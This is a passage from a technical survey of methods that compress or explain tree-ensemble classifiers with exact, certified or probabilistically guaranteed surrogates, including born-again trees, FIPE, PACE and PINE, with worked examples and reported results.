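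Computing time depended mainly on the number of features, growing exponentially with it, and much less on the number of trees. Larger training sets made the method faster because the trees in each forest became more alike and used fewer distinct thresholds. On the breast cancer dataset, minimising depth took 39 seconds and minimising leaves took 23 minutes. On most of the other datasets, both took less than a second.

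### Removing branches that no training record reaches

An exact tree must reproduce the forest's label even for an impossible record, such as one with both "male" and "pregnant". Vidal and Schiffer therefore tried pruning the finished trees. Working from the bottom up, they removed each test that had training records on only one side, and kept that side. This reduced the depth-minimal trees from an average of 567.0 leaves to 32.8, fewer than the forests had. Average accuracy on the test data went from 0.804 to 0.803.

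The pruned tree still gives every training record the forest's label, because those records end up in the same leaves as before, but it is no longer guaranteed to match the forest on any other input. In the three-tree example, suppose no training record has both x₁ > 4 and x₂ ≤ 1. Pruning removes the test x₁ ≤ 4, so the tree labels every input with x₂ ≤ 1 as A, including (5, 0.5), which the original ensemble labels B.

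Pruning changed some of the forests' predictions, even though accuracy barely moved. On the breast cancer data, accuracy fell from 0.953 to 0.946, so the pruned tree and the forest disagreed on at least about 0.7% of test cases. On the diabetes data, accuracy rose from 0.746 to 0.750, and on seeds it stayed at 0.790 while the F1 score rose from 0.479 to 0.481, so some predictions changed on both. The paper doesn't report the pruned trees' fidelity on test cases, which would have measured the disagreement.

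A pruned tree may be a good replacement for the forest if only accuracy matters. As a surrogate, it belongs with the trees that match the forest on every recorded case but may differ from it on new inputs. Users can reduce this risk by keeping the unpruned tree and running new inputs through both, since any difference in their labels means that pruning changed the prediction.

### An exact tree that isn't the smallest

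Vidal and Schiffer also developed a faster method that still matches the ensemble exactly but doesn't guarantee a tree of minimal size. For each region, it draws 1,000 random cells and looks up their labels. If the labels differ, it chooses the test that separates them best and repeats the process on the two smaller regions.

Even if all 1,000 labels are the same, the region may still contain a rare exception, so the method uses an integer programming solver to either prove that every cell in the region has that label or find one that doesn't. If the solver finds a proof, the region becomes a leaf; otherwise, the method keeps splitting. Random sampling therefore affects only the choice of tests, not whether the tree matches the ensemble exactly.

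On the six datasets, the method took 0.28 seconds on average, compared with 6.74 seconds to minimise depth and 234 seconds to minimise leaves. Its trees were about 23% deeper than the shallowest possible and had about 20% more leaves than the minimum. The increase in leaves is modest compared with the depth-minimal trees, which averaged two and a half times the minimum. The method also finished within a minute on larger datasets, including one with over 130,000 records and 50 features.

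### Larger forests and boosted ensembles

A boosted ensemble also combines many trees, but trains them in sequence so that each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) shows that forests and boosted ensembles still make predictions in nearly the same way. Both add up their trees' outputs, but only a forest then divides the total by the number of trees.

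Every tree's output is constant within a cell, so the total is constant too, and the recursion works unchanged. Vidal and Ferry therefore describe the method as covering boosted ensembles, although the 2020 experiments used only random forests. However, if a total is very close to the decision threshold, a rounding error could give the whole cell the wrong label.

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, applied the faster method to forests of 100 trees with a depth of up to five. They used the exact tree to find the smallest change to an input that gives it a different label, known as an optimal counterfactual explanation. Each leaf is a box of inputs with one label, so the task is to find the nearest box with a different label. They stored the boxes in a branching search index so that a program can quickly rule out distant ones.

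| Dataset | Records | Time to extract and index the boxes | Nodes in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 6,907 | 0.2 seconds | 280 |
| Credit risk (FICO) | 10,459 | 0.9 seconds | 4,790 |
| Seeds | 210 | 120 seconds | 1.64 million |
| Breast cancer | 683 | 557 seconds | 2.48 million |
| Diabetes | 768 | 468 seconds | 4.54 million |

About half the nodes in such an index are end points, and each end point holds at least one box. The exact tree for the diabetes forest therefore has more than two million leaves, of which at most 768 can contain a record from the dataset. The type of feature largely explains the differences. The reoffending data has 13 yes-or-no features, which allow only 8,192 possible inputs however many trees the forest has, whereas the diabetes data has eight numerical features, each with many possible thresholds.

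A tree with two million leaves is too large for a person to read, but a computer can still use it to find optimal counterfactuals. After the 468 seconds of preparation, finding 1,000 of them for the diabetes forest took 32 seconds. The best existing exact method, which solves a new optimisation problem for each input, took almost 12 hours. In one of the breast cancer examples, raising a single score from 4 to 5 changed the label from benign to malignant. Because the tree matches the forest everywhere, the same change would also change the forest's label, and no smaller change would. An approximate surrogate can't guarantee this. Khouna and colleagues say that extracting the boxes is the main obstacle to handling larger forests.

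Before the born-again method existed, *Computing Affine Combinations, Distances, and Correlations for Recursive Partition Functions* (2015) presented an algorithm that computes one tree to represent several, and warned that the resulting tree might have too many nodes to understand.

Di Teodoro, Monaci and Palagi (2024), in *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability*, avoid this by fixing the tree's depth in advance at the maximum depth of the forest's trees. To compensate, they allow each test to compare a weighted sum of several features with a threshold. Their solver searches for the tree whose predictions differ from the forest's on the fewest training records, with a penalty for using features that are rare in the forest. The tree must also put two records in the same leaf if the forest usually does so. The resulting tree is shallow, but it only approximates the forest, and its tests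 are harder to read than tests on a single feature.

### Rebuilding the tree without seeing the ensemble

The exact methods described so far all need the ensemble's thresholds. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows how an outsider can build an identical tree without them, if a service returns labels and optimal counterfactuals. The method takes a box of inputs, submits its centre, and requests the nearest input in the box with a different label. If there is one, the method splits the box at the feature values that changed. Otherwise, the box becomes a leaf.

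Suppose that in the three-tree example x₁ ranges from 0 to 6 and x₂ from 0 to 3. The centre, (3, 1.5), has label B. The nearest input with label A is (3, 1), so the method splits at x₂ ≤ 1. The centre of the lower part, (3, 0.5), has label A, and the nearest change of label is just above x₁ = 4. The centre of the upper part, (3, 2), has label B, and the nearest change is at x₁ = 2. Splitting at these values leaves four boxes, each with a single label. The method has then rebuilt the depth-2 tree, using seven requests for counterfactuals.

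In the worst case, the method produces a separate leaf for each cell, and the number of requests is one less than twice the number of cells, or 11 in this example. Khouna and colleagues compare this with the number of requests someone would need to confirm a classifier they already knew. They prove that no method based on repeatedly dividing the input space can guarantee a better ratio. A user can stop early and keep a provisional tree, but that tree may disagree with the classifier.

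The guarantee depends on the service always finding the nearest input with a different label within the requested box. If the service uses an approximate search, finding no such input doesn't prove that the box has only one label. Khouna and colleagues present the method as an attack on companies that want to keep their models secret. An outside auditor with the same access could use it to obtain an exact surrogate that the company had no part in choosing.

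## Finding disagreements and removing them one by one

The born-again method works through regions of the input space until it has covered all of them. Another route to exact agreement starts with a handful of inputs and adds more only where the surrogate goes wrong. It repeats two steps:

1. Fit the smallest model that agrees with the classifier on a finite set of inputs.
2. Search the whole domain for a counterexample. If there is one, add it to the set and go back to step 1.

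If an exhaustive search finds no counterexample, the surrogate matches the classifier on every input in the domain. The set of collected inputs can stay small because one counterexample often rules out many candidate surrogates. If no surrogate of the permitted size matches the classifier on this set, none can match it on the whole domain, and the loop can stop.

Suppose a lender's ensemble has three trees with one test each. The first approves anyone who earns more than €20,000, the second requires more than €30,000, and the third requires more than €40,000. The majority decides. The lender wants to keep as few trees as possible and starts with two applicants, one who earns €10,000 and is refused, and one who earns €50,000 and is approved.

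| Round | Incomes to match | Tree kept | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10,000 and €50,000 | €20,000 | €25,000: the ensemble refuses, the tree approves |
| 2 | the same and €25,000 | €40,000 | €35,000: the ensemble approves, the tree refuses |
| 3 | the same and €35,000 | €30,000 | none |

Round 1 could have used any of the trees. Choosing the €30,000 tree would have ended the loop sooner, because it gives the same label as the whole ensemble for every income.

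### A constraint for each input and rival class

*Free Lunch in the Forest*, by Emine and colleagues, introduces Functionally Identical Pruning of Ensembles (FIPE), which applies this loop to tree ensembles. FIPE leaves the trees unchanged but gives each one a new weight of zero or more, and removes those with a weight of zero.

Let hₘ(c, x) be the score that tree m gives to class c for input x, and let wₘ be the tree's new weight. If the original ensemble labels x as y, the reweighted one does the same as long as y has a higher weighted total than every rival class c:

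the sum over m of wₘ × (hₘ(y, x) − hₘ(c, x)) > 0

The left-hand side is y's margin over c. With K classes, each input adds K − 1 of these constraints. The scores are known because the program has already run every tree on x. Only the weights are unknown, so the constraints are linear.

Solvers have trouble with strict inequalities, so FIPE requires each margin to be at least 1 rather than greater than 0. This rules out no useful solution. Suppose some weights give positive margins on every input in the set, and the smallest margin is 0.02. Multiplying all the weights by 50 raises that margin to 1 and changes no label, because every class's total grows by the same factor.

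In the lender's example, a vote for the ensemble's label counts as +1 and a vote against it as −1. By round 3 the constraints are

- for €10,000 and €50,000: w₂₀ + w₃₀ + w₄₀ ≥ 1
- for €25,000: −w₂₀ + w₃₀ + w₄₀ ≥ 1
- for €35,000: w₂₀ + w₃₀ − w₄₀ ≥ 1

Setting w₃₀ to 1 and the other weights to 0 satisfies all of them, and no other tree can do so alone.

### Fewest trees or smallest total weight

FIPE has two versions, which differ in what they minimise. One minimises the number of trees it keeps. It gives each tree a 0-or-1 variable uₘ, requires wₘ ≤ W × uₘ for some large number W, and minimises the sum of the uₘ. The result is the smallest set of the original trees that can reproduce every label, but finding it is NP-hard.

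The other version minimises the sum of the weights. This is a linear program, which solvers handle quickly. The margins must be at least 1, because if they only had to be positive, halving all the weights would always give a better solution. The method tends to remove trees because the linear program always has a best solution with no more nonzero weights than constraints.

The smallest total weight doesn't always mean the fewest trees. Suppose the set contains two inputs, and one tree gives the right class 65% and its rival 35% on both, a margin of 0.3. Two other trees each have a margin of 1 on one input and 0 on the other. The first tree can match both labels alone with a weight of 3.33. The other two need a weight of 1 each, a total of 2, so minimising the total weight keeps two trees when one would be enough. Minimising the total weight and minimising the number of trees both reproduce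 the ensemble's labels, because the constraints are the same.

### Searching paths instead of inputs

To find a counterexample, FIPE takes a pair of classes, y and c. Among all inputs that the original ensemble labels y, it looks for the one where the pruned ensemble gives c the largest lead over y. If that lead is positive, the input is a counterexample. FIPE runs this search for each ordered pair of classes, so two classes require two searches and ten classes require 90.

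Each search is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Its variables describe the path that an input takes through each tree:

- Each node has a variable that equals 1 if the input passes through it and 0 otherwise. The root's variable is 1, and the variables of a node's two children add up to the node's own, so the input reaches exactly one leaf per tree.
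- Each threshold has a variable that equals 1 if the input is above it. A path can turn right at a test only if this variable is 1, and left only if it is 0.
- The variables for thresholds on the same feature must be in order, because an income above €40,000 is also above €30,000. Without this rule, the solver could combine a leaf for high incomes in one tree with a leaf for low incomes in another, and return an applicant who can't exist.

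Each tree's scores are fixed once its leaf is chosen, so both ensembles' totals are linear in the variables that select the leaves. The solver returns a combination of leaves, and the centre of the box they define is the counterexample.

These formulas can miss a disagreement when two classes tie. If the pruned ensemble gives y and c the same total, the lead is zero and the search finds no counterexample, even though the tie-breaking rule might choose c. A cautious user can also treat a lead of zero as a disagreement.

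### Why the loop ends, and what a timeout means

Inputs that reach the same leaf in every tree form a cell. The original ensemble gives every input in a cell the same label, and so does any reweighted version, though the two labels may differ. Once a counterexample is in the set, every later candidate therefore matches the original on the counterexample's whole cell, and no later search can return an input from that cell. Each round rules out at least one cell, and the number of cells is at most the product of the trees' leaf counts, so the process must end.

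For 50 trees with two leaves each, that limit is 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, so the proof doesn't show that the loop ends in a reasonable time. It did in the experiments, where FIPE needed an average of 57 searches on the hardest dataset for ensembles of 50 trees, and fewer than 200 for ensembles of 1,000.

A counterexample is easy to verify by running both models on it, but to show that none exists, the solver must rule out every combination of leaves. Yajima and Matsui point out in *PINE* that agreement is not certified if the solver reaches its time limit without finding a counterexample. The solver keeps an upper bound on the largest possible lead, and if that bound falls below zero, no counterexample exists. If time runs out while the bound is still above zero, for example at 0.4, there may be a counterexample that the solver hasn't reached. Yajima and Matsui allowed 120 seconds per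 search, and every search in their main experiments gave a definite answer. They advise publishing the solver's final status with the result.

If the loop stops early, the latest ensemble still matches the original on every input in the set, like any surrogate that fits a finite dataset. If FIPE is minimising the number of trees, an exact match on all possible inputs needs at least as many trees as the latest ensemble has, because adding constraints can never reduce the minimum.

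#### A faster search

FIPE looks for the largest disagreement, although any disagreement would be enough. Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, ask the solver only for some input on which the two ensembles differ. This usually takes more rounds, but each is much quicker. On random forests, their search reached certified agreement about 37 times faster than FIPE's in the least favourable setting. With 200 trees and a limit of 20 hours, both searches finished on five of 11 datasets, and the new one alone finished on another five.

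The solver accepts only whole numbers, so the weights are multiplied by a billion and rounded. The certificate therefore covers the ensemble with rounded weights, which could label an input differently from the original ensemble when two classes almost tie.

PACE can also train new trees before it prunes. The linear program gives each constraint a dual value, which measures how much that constraint adds to the total weight. A new tree is worth adding if its margins, each multiplied by the matching dual value, add up to more than 1. PACE finds such a tree by ordinary training on weighted examples. With forests of 50 one-test trees, Akkerman and colleagues ended up with fewer trees than FIPE on six of 11 datasets and the same number on the rest. On house prices they kept nine trees instead of 14, but it took 20 minutes instead of 13 seconds.

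### How many trees FIPE removes

The main experiments in *Free Lunch in the Forest* use AdaBoost, a boosting method. The table shows averages over five runs for ensembles of 50 trees. The tree counts come from the version that minimises the number of trees.

| Dataset | Trees kept out of 50 | Time, fewest trees | Time, smallest total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsars (HTRU2) | 9 | 25 s | 26 s |
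| Electricity prices (ELEC2) | 12 | 3 s | 7 s |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 13 | 72 s | 14 s |
| Credit risk (FICO) | 16 | 456 s | 30 s |
| Breast cancer | 20 | 166 s | 13 s |
| Diabetes | 25 | 189 s | 16 s |
| Radar signals (Ionosphere) | 27 | 4,475 s | 132 s |
| House prices (House-16H) | 35 | 643 s | 235 s |

Every pruned ensemble agreed with its original on all the test data, as the certificate guarantees. Minimising the total weight kept the same number of trees on ten of the 11 datasets and one more tree on the eleventh. On the radar data, it cut the time from 75 minutes to about two.

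Pruning methods without these constraints are less faithful to the original ensemble. When three of them were used to cut ensembles of 100 trees to the same sizes as FIPE's, the best method's pruned ensembles agreed with the originals on 87.6% of test cases, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 81.7%.

FIPE can remove a larger share of the trees in larger ensembles. It kept an average of 79 trees out of 1,000, although certifying the result took seven and a half hours on the house price data. On COMPAS, it kept 13 trees whether the ensemble had 50 or 1,000. Each of these trees has one test, and this version of the data has 12 yes-or-no features. Any weighted vote of the trees therefore reduces to 12 feature weights and a constant, which probably explains why FIPE kept 13. The credit data has 17 yes-or-no features, and the count levelled off at 18 there.

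FIPE removes far fewer trees when they are deeper. In several kinds of ensemble with 50 trees, it kept 33% to 39% of the trees when each had one test, but 77% to 80% when they had a depth of three. Minimising the total weight also becomes a worse substitute for minimising the number of trees. For an XGBoost ensemble (a popular kind of boosting) with a depth of three on the COMPAS data, minimising the weight kept 25 trees when 14 were enough. The results also vary widely between datasets. In *PINE*, which tested XGBoost ensembles of 30 trees with a depth of two, FIPE removed 71% of the trees on one dataset but 2.7% on a collection of spam emails.

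### What pruning does for a reader

A smaller ensemble is easier to inspect but may still be hard to read. Following one decision by the pruned house price ensemble means looking up 35 votes and adding their weights. The original weights also don't show which trees matter. In a credit risk ensemble of 200 trees, FIPE raised the weight of one late tree from about 30 to about 1,300 to compensate for others it removed.

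The COMPAS ensemble is a better case because it reduces to one weight per yes-or-no feature and a constant. This makes it a scoring system, in which the reader adds up points and compares the total with a threshold. Vidal and Ferry count scoring systems among the easiest models to understand, but the ones they describe use small whole numbers. FIPE's weights can be any positive numbers. Rounding them could change some labels, so the user would have to run the search again on the rounded version.

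FIPE preserves only the predicted labels, so the probabilities can change. In the lender's example, two of the three original trees approve an applicant who earns €35,000, so a lender that uses the share of votes as a probability gets 67%. With the single remaining tree, the lender gets 100%. Preserving the probabilities too would require different constraints, and fewer trees could usually be removed.

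### Learning from queries

The loop resembles a theory of learning that Dana Angluin developed in the 1980s, in which a learner tries to identify a hidden function by asking two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner submits an input and receives its label. In an equivalence query, it submits a complete guess at the function and receives either confirmation that the guess is right or a counterexample. For some families of functions, a learner with both kinds of query can identify the function exactly after a manageable number of questions.

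In FIPE, running the original ensemble on an input answers a membership query, and the solver answers equivalence queries. But the solver needs to know every threshold and weight in the ensemble, so someone who can only submit inputs and see labels has no way to get an equivalence query answered. The counterfactual service that Khouna and colleagues used is a partial exception, because it can confirm that a single leaf is correct for a given box.

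Without such a service, the usual substitute is random testing. The learner draws inputs at random and accepts the guess if it matches the classifier on all of them. A bad guess can pass by luck, and a loop with many rounds offers many chances for that to happen. Angluin's solution is to make each test longer than the one before. To keep the overall chance of accepting a guess that disagrees on more than a share ε of inputs below δ, test number i needs

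(ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2)/ε inputs

The chance of a wrong acceptance is then at most δ/2 in the first test, δ/4 in the second and so on, so the total chance is no more than δ. With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, the first test needs 369 inputs and the tenth needs 993.

The result is a guarantee that the surrogate is "probably approximately correct", or PAC, a standard that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. With at least 95% probability, the surrogate disagrees with the classifier on at most 1% of inputs drawn from the tester's distribution. This is weaker than a certificate, which rules out all disagreements with certainty, so the loop can end while some disagreements remain. Suppose only one applicant in 1,000 earns between €30,000 and €40,000. In round 2 of the lender's example, a random test of 439 applicants would have a 64% chance of including none of them. If it included none, the lender would keep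 the €40,000 tree and turn down people whom the ensemble approves.

### Decision trees with a probabilistic guarantee

A learner can also get a PAC guarantee from a single random sample, without a loop. Suppose there are N candidate surrogates. If a candidate disagrees with the classifier on more than a share ε of inputs, the probability that it matches the classifier on all m sampled inputs is below (1 − ε)ᵐ, and so below e^(−εm). The probability that any such candidate matches on the whole sample is therefore below N·e^(−εm). *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models* (2021) gives ln(N/δ)/ε as the sample size that keeps this probability below δ.

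*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) extends this bound to surrogates that disagree with the classifier on up to k of the sampled inputs, since a small tree rarely matches all of them. A higher k requires a larger sample. The paper tests the method on four language models from the BERT family, which fill in missing words. Each test sentence described a person by period of birth, place of birth and occupation, such as a singer born in Africa after 1970, with the first word left out. The label was whichever of "he" or "she" the model rated more likely to be the missing word.

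They set ε to 20% and δ to 10%. For a tree with three tests and up to ten mismatches, their formula required 277 examples. Trees with 18 tests matched every training example for all four models. Occupation influenced the choice of pronoun most. The most common rule in the extracted trees was that a nurse is "she", while industrialists, footballers and boxers were "he".

The guarantee is loose, because a tree can disagree with the model on 72 of the 360 possible sentences and still meet the standard, if all are equally likely. With so few sentences, it would also have been practical to label every one and check for exact agreement. The experiment is more useful as a trial of a method for domains too large to list.

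The sample sizes also depend on a doubtful count of the candidate trees. Ozaki and colleagues take the number of trees with n tests on 22 features to be n²², which is about 4 × 10²⁷ for 18 tests. But there are about 478 million ways to arrange 18 tests in a tree and 22¹⁸ ways to assign features to them, which makes about 7 × 10³² trees. With that figure, the standard bound requires about 390 examples instead of the 321 they calculated. Many of these trees make identical predictions, so a more careful count might lower that requirement.

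In an earlier study of the same language models, Blum and colleagues (2023) used a method closer to the counterexample loop. They adapted one of Angluin's algorithms to learn "if–then" rules, replacing equivalence queries with random tests. According to Ozaki and colleagues, the study gave no PAC guarantee because it limited the number of these tests, but could have given one without the limit.

A PAC guarantee may also compare the surrogate with something other than the classifier. If no tree of the permitted size fits the sample, the theory guarantees only a tree close to the best one of that size, and *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models* warns that even the best one may be far from the classifier. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) calls an extracted tree "(ε, δ)-exact" if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it agrees on at least a share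 1 − ε of inputs with the tree that the same procedure would grow from unlimited samples. That tree can itself disagree with the classifier, so a tree that is "exact" in this sense may match the classifier poorly.

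## Requiring agreement only where real inputs occur

Exact pruning sometimes keeps trees only because they affect inputs that can't occur. Suppose a tool for predicting reoffending has two yes-or-no features, "no prior offences" and "more than three prior offences", and combines three trees with equal votes. The first tree votes "reoffend" for anyone with more than three prior offences. The second votes "reoffend" unless the person has no prior offences. The third never votes "reoffend".

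| No prior offences | More than three | Votes for "reoffend" | Ensemble | First tree alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0 | no | no |
| no | no | 1 | no | no |
| no | yes | 2 | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | 1 | no | yes |

The first tree alone gives the ensemble's label in every row except the last, which cannot describe a real person. But FIPE requires agreement on every input, and no two trees can produce a clear majority for the ensemble's label in all four rows, so it has to keep all three.

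In *PINE*, Yajima and Matsui found this same combination among the counterexamples for the COMPAS reoffending data. On the Adult census data, one counterexample was a never-married wife with a preschool education and 13.5 years of schooling. Emine and colleagues had already suggested in *Free Lunch in the Forest* that requiring agreement only on plausible inputs might allow more pruning. Yajima and Matsui's method, PINE (Pruning with In-distribution Equivalence), does this by limiting FIPE's counterexample search to a region of plausible inputs. On an artificial dataset with two features, FIPE reduced an ensemble of 30 trees to 11, and PINE reduced the same ensemble to four.

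### Scoring how plausible an input is

PINE needs a probability model of the inputs that a solver can handle. It uses a Chow–Liu tree, a joint distribution in which each feature depends directly on at most one other. The fitting procedure measures how much each pair of features reveals about each other and links the most informative pairs without forming a loop. If feature r is the starting point, the probability of an input is

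P(x) = P(xᵣ) × the product over every other feature j of P(xⱼ | the feature that j depends on)

PINE first divides each numerical feature into up to four bins. The plausibility score is s(x) = −ln P(x), so a lower score means a more plausible input.

Suppose 300 people in the data have no prior offences, so none of them has more than three. PINE adds one imaginary record for each answer, yes and no, to whether a person has more than three. The model therefore gives "more than three" a probability of 1/302 among these people rather than zero. If the two features are linked, the impossible combination adds ln 302, or about 5.7, to the score, while the ordinary answer adds only 0.003.

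The score is a sum of logarithms, so PINE can add it to the solver's search as a linear constraint. With eight features and four bins each, this takes 32 variables for the bins and 112 for pairs of bins on linked features, while listing every combination of bins would take 65,536. PINE also moves the bin edges to thresholds that the ensemble uses. Otherwise the region the solver searches could differ from the one the score defines, and the solver might miss counterexamples.

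### The cut-off and the guarantee

PINE sets the cut-off τ using n calibration records that it didn't use to fit the ensemble or the score. The user chooses α, the share of future inputs that may fall outside the region. The cut-off is then the k-th smallest of the calibration records' scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

With 99 calibration records and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the next applicant comes from the same population, their score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99. In the first 90 places it is no higher than the cut-off, so the applicant falls inside the region with a probability of at least 90%. This method is called split conformal prediction. Even if the Chow–Liu tree describes the population badly, the region still covers the required share of inputs, although it is a less sensible region.

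The pruned ensemble gives the original label everywhere in the region, so

probability of the same label ≥ probability of falling inside ≥ 1 − α

The first inequality requires the solver to finish every search. The second requires the calibration records and the future input to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all are independent draws from one population. The 1 − α coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. With α at 0.1 and about 123 calibration records, as in the Pima-Diabetes dataset, the true coverage would typically differ from one set to another by two or three percentage points.

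The cut-off τ also limits how many combinations of bins the region can contain. Each combination in the region has a score of at most τ, so its probability is at least e^(−τ). Their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so there are at most e^τ of them. In the example with eight features, a cut-off of 8 would leave at most 2,980 of the 65,536 combinations. Raising α lowers the cut-off and therefore this limit. The solver may still have more than e^τ cases to rule out, because one combination can contain many of the ensemble's cells.

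### How many more trees PINE removes

Yajima and Matsui tested PINE on 12 datasets, using boosted ensembles of 30 trees of depth two. Raising α from 0.05 to 0.8 increased the average share of trees removed from 44.6% to 67.8% and lowered average test fidelity from 99.96% to 99.15%. FIPE removed about 35% of trees on average. The table gives results for seven of the datasets.

| Dataset | Removed by FIPE | Removed, α = 0.05 | Removed, α = 0.8 | Fidelity, α = 0.8 |
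|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 2.7% | 6.0% | 48.7% | 99.4% |
| Software defects (JM1) | 6.0% | 21.3% | 56.0% | 99.9% |
| Pima-Diabetes | 17.3% | 22.7% | 55.3% | 98.3% |
| Census income (Adult) | 21.3% | 21.3% | 47.3% | 100.0% |
| Breast cancer | 26.0% | 32.7% | 88.0% | 98.2% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 58.0% | 77.3% | 82.7% | 100.0% |
| Balance scale | 71.3% | 72.0% | 74.7% | 96.0% |

On Pima-Diabetes, the pruned ensemble has about 13 trees instead of FIPE's 25 and changes the label of two or three of the roughly 154 people in the test set. Someone who wants fewer changes could set α to 0.2, which removed 30.0% of the trees without changing any test prediction.

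Restricting the domain doesn't help when every possible input is plausible, as in the balance scale data. Its 625 records cover every combination of four features with five values each. Raising α to 0.8 removed hardly any more trees than FIPE, but changed 4% of the test predictions.

A smaller region usually also makes the search faster. On the spam data, the search took almost 15 minutes with FIPE and six seconds with α at 0.8. But the plausibility constraint complicates each search, and on the census data one low setting of α took about four minutes, compared with 75 seconds for FIPE.

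With α at 0.8, PINE guarantees agreement on only 20% of future inputs, but the measured fidelities are far higher. This is probably partly because PINE starts its search with all the records used to fit the ensemble and requires agreement on every one, including those outside the region. Outside the region, the pruned ensemble is therefore like any surrogate that matches a finite dataset. The experiments don't include a version that matches only the fitting records, which would show how much the region adds.

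#### Choosing α

Yajima and Matsui suggest choosing α by testing the pruned ensembles on another set of held-out records. Their simpler rule is to take the largest α that reaches a target fidelity on those records. With a 95% target, this gave α = 0.95 on all 12 datasets, which removed 70.8% of the trees and gave an average test fidelity of 98.8%. With a 99% target, average test fidelity was 98.76%, slightly below the target.

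Their stricter rule requires a statistical upper bound on the disagreement rate, corrected for trying eight values of α. Certifying 99% fidelity this way takes about 505 held-out records, even if the models agree on all of them. The four smallest datasets have too few records, and the rule left the original ensemble unpruned on four datasets.

This test can certify 95% fidelity for an ensemble whose region covers only 5% of inputs. It is more informative than the region for someone interested only in the average rate of agreement. The region, however, identifies particular inputs on which agreement is certain. As *PINE* points out, checking a new input only requires calculating its score and comparing it with the cut-off.

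### Equal accuracy, different decisions

On Pima-Diabetes, three pruning methods that aim only for accuracy kept their accuracy close to the original ensemble's, but their fidelity differed widely even when they removed the same share of trees. Yajima and Matsui compared PINE with 18 such methods across all 12 datasets, letting each keep as many trees as PINE did. PINE's average fidelity was 99.6%, while the others ranged from 86.6% to 96.7%.

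A strict limit on lost accuracy doesn't prevent pruning from changing predictions. ForestPrune, which cuts off the lower levels of trees, was allowed to lose half a percentage point of accuracy on validation data. On COMPAS it removed 98.3% of the leaves and changed the prediction for about one person in ten (90.1% fidelity). On Pima-Diabetes its fidelity was 92.2%.

These changes affect typical people too. On the census data, ForestPrune's fidelity was 96.0% overall but 94.0% in the region that is most plausible by PINE's measure. PINE's fidelity there was 100%, which is guaranteed when the searches finish.

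### Deeper trees

Like FIPE, PINE removes far fewer trees when the trees are deeper. The next table gives averages over the 12 datasets for ensembles of 30 trees, with α = 0.8.

| Depth | Trees removed | Time | Datasets with at most 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.9% | 4 s | 0 |
| 3 | 51.1% | 22 s | 1 |
| 4 | 38.3% | 180 s | 3 |
| 5 | 34.4% | 933 s | 6 |

Fidelity stayed near 99% throughout. Yajima and Matsui argue that deeper trees divide the inputs into smaller regions, so more trees affect the label somewhere and PINE can't remove them. Adding trees mainly makes PINE slower. At a depth of three, going from 10 to 50 trees raised the average time from two seconds to almost 13 minutes, while the share of trees removed stayed between 39% and 51%.

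At a depth of four, on the ten two-class datasets, ForestPrune removed 74% of the leaves in 12 seconds, with 95.6% fidelity. PINE removed 29% in 200 seconds, with 99.9% fidelity. Which is better depends on how much a changed decision matters.

### Leaving out uncertain predictions

PACE, the method of Akkerman and colleagues, restricts the domain in two ways. It measures plausibility with an isolation forest, a set of trees that split the data at random. Unusual inputs tend to end up alone after fewer splits than typical ones. PACE can also ignore inputs on which the original ensemble is uncertain, by requiring agreement only where the winning class leads every other class by more than a margin η. With two classes and weights that add up to 1, setting η to 0.1 excludes every input for which the winner has 55% of the vote or less. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues,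 2024) had already used confidence in a similar way to compare neural networks with their pruned versions.

Ignoring uncertain predictions can make an ensemble far smaller. On the FICO credit data, PACE reduced a forest of 100 trees to 58 when it had to match every prediction. When it could ignore uncertain ones (η = 0.1), it needed only three trees of depth two, few enough to read. When it instead had to match predictions only on plausible inputs, with about 40% of inputs treated as outliers, it needed 18 trees with pruning alone and four when it could also train new trees.

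Akkerman and colleagues justify the margin by noting that equally accurate models often disagree about individuals. If another good model could easily have decided the other way, matching a 51–49 vote may only preserve an arbitrary choice. That is a good reason to accept the smaller ensemble as a replacement, but a less convincing one for using it to explain past decisions. An applicant refused by 51 votes to 49 was still refused, and borderline applicants may have the most reason to ask why.

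PACE's guarantee is also harder to use than PINE's. A user can't tell from the surrogate alone whether the guarantee covers a prediction, because checking that the prediction was confident enough requires running the original ensemble. PACE also doesn't calibrate its region to cover a known share of future inputs, and it drops training records outside the region before pruning. Akkerman and colleagues report the size of the pruned ensembles and the time taken, but not how many test predictions changed.

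### Who falls outside the region

A low plausibility score can mean that a person's combination of features is impossible or merely rare. A 19-year-old widow who owns a house may score as badly as somebody recorded as having both no prior offences and more than three. PINE's guarantee is an average over the population, so with α at 0.05, a group that makes up 4% of applicants could lie entirely outside the region. If the 0.85% of predictions that changed at α = 0.8 all belonged to a group making up 2% of people, predictions would have changed for more than two in five of its members.

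A lender with enough records could calibrate a separate cut-off for each group of concern, so that the region covers the same share of each. Another option is to exclude only impossible inputs. Vidal and Ferry describe a related solver method, used to find counterfactual explanations, that accepts logical rules about features as constraints. FIPE's search builds on that method. A rule that nobody has both no prior offences and more than three would alone reduce the three trees in the opening example to one. Excluding only impossible inputs leaves out no real person, but someone has to write the rules, and the pruned ensemble must still match the original on inputs that are possible but very unlikely.

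The guarantee can also weaken when the population changes. Suppose a lender calibrates the region on salaried employees and then starts lending to students, and only 60% of the new applicants fall inside it. The two ensembles still agree on all of that 60%, because neither ensemble has changed. But the lender can no longer count on 95% agreement. In their conference slides for *PINE*, Yajima and Matsui list the lack of a guarantee under such shifts as a drawback. They propose monitoring the region and recalibrating after detecting a shift. If recalibration raises the cut-off, the lender also has to repeat the counterexample search, because the old certificate doesn't cover the added inputs.

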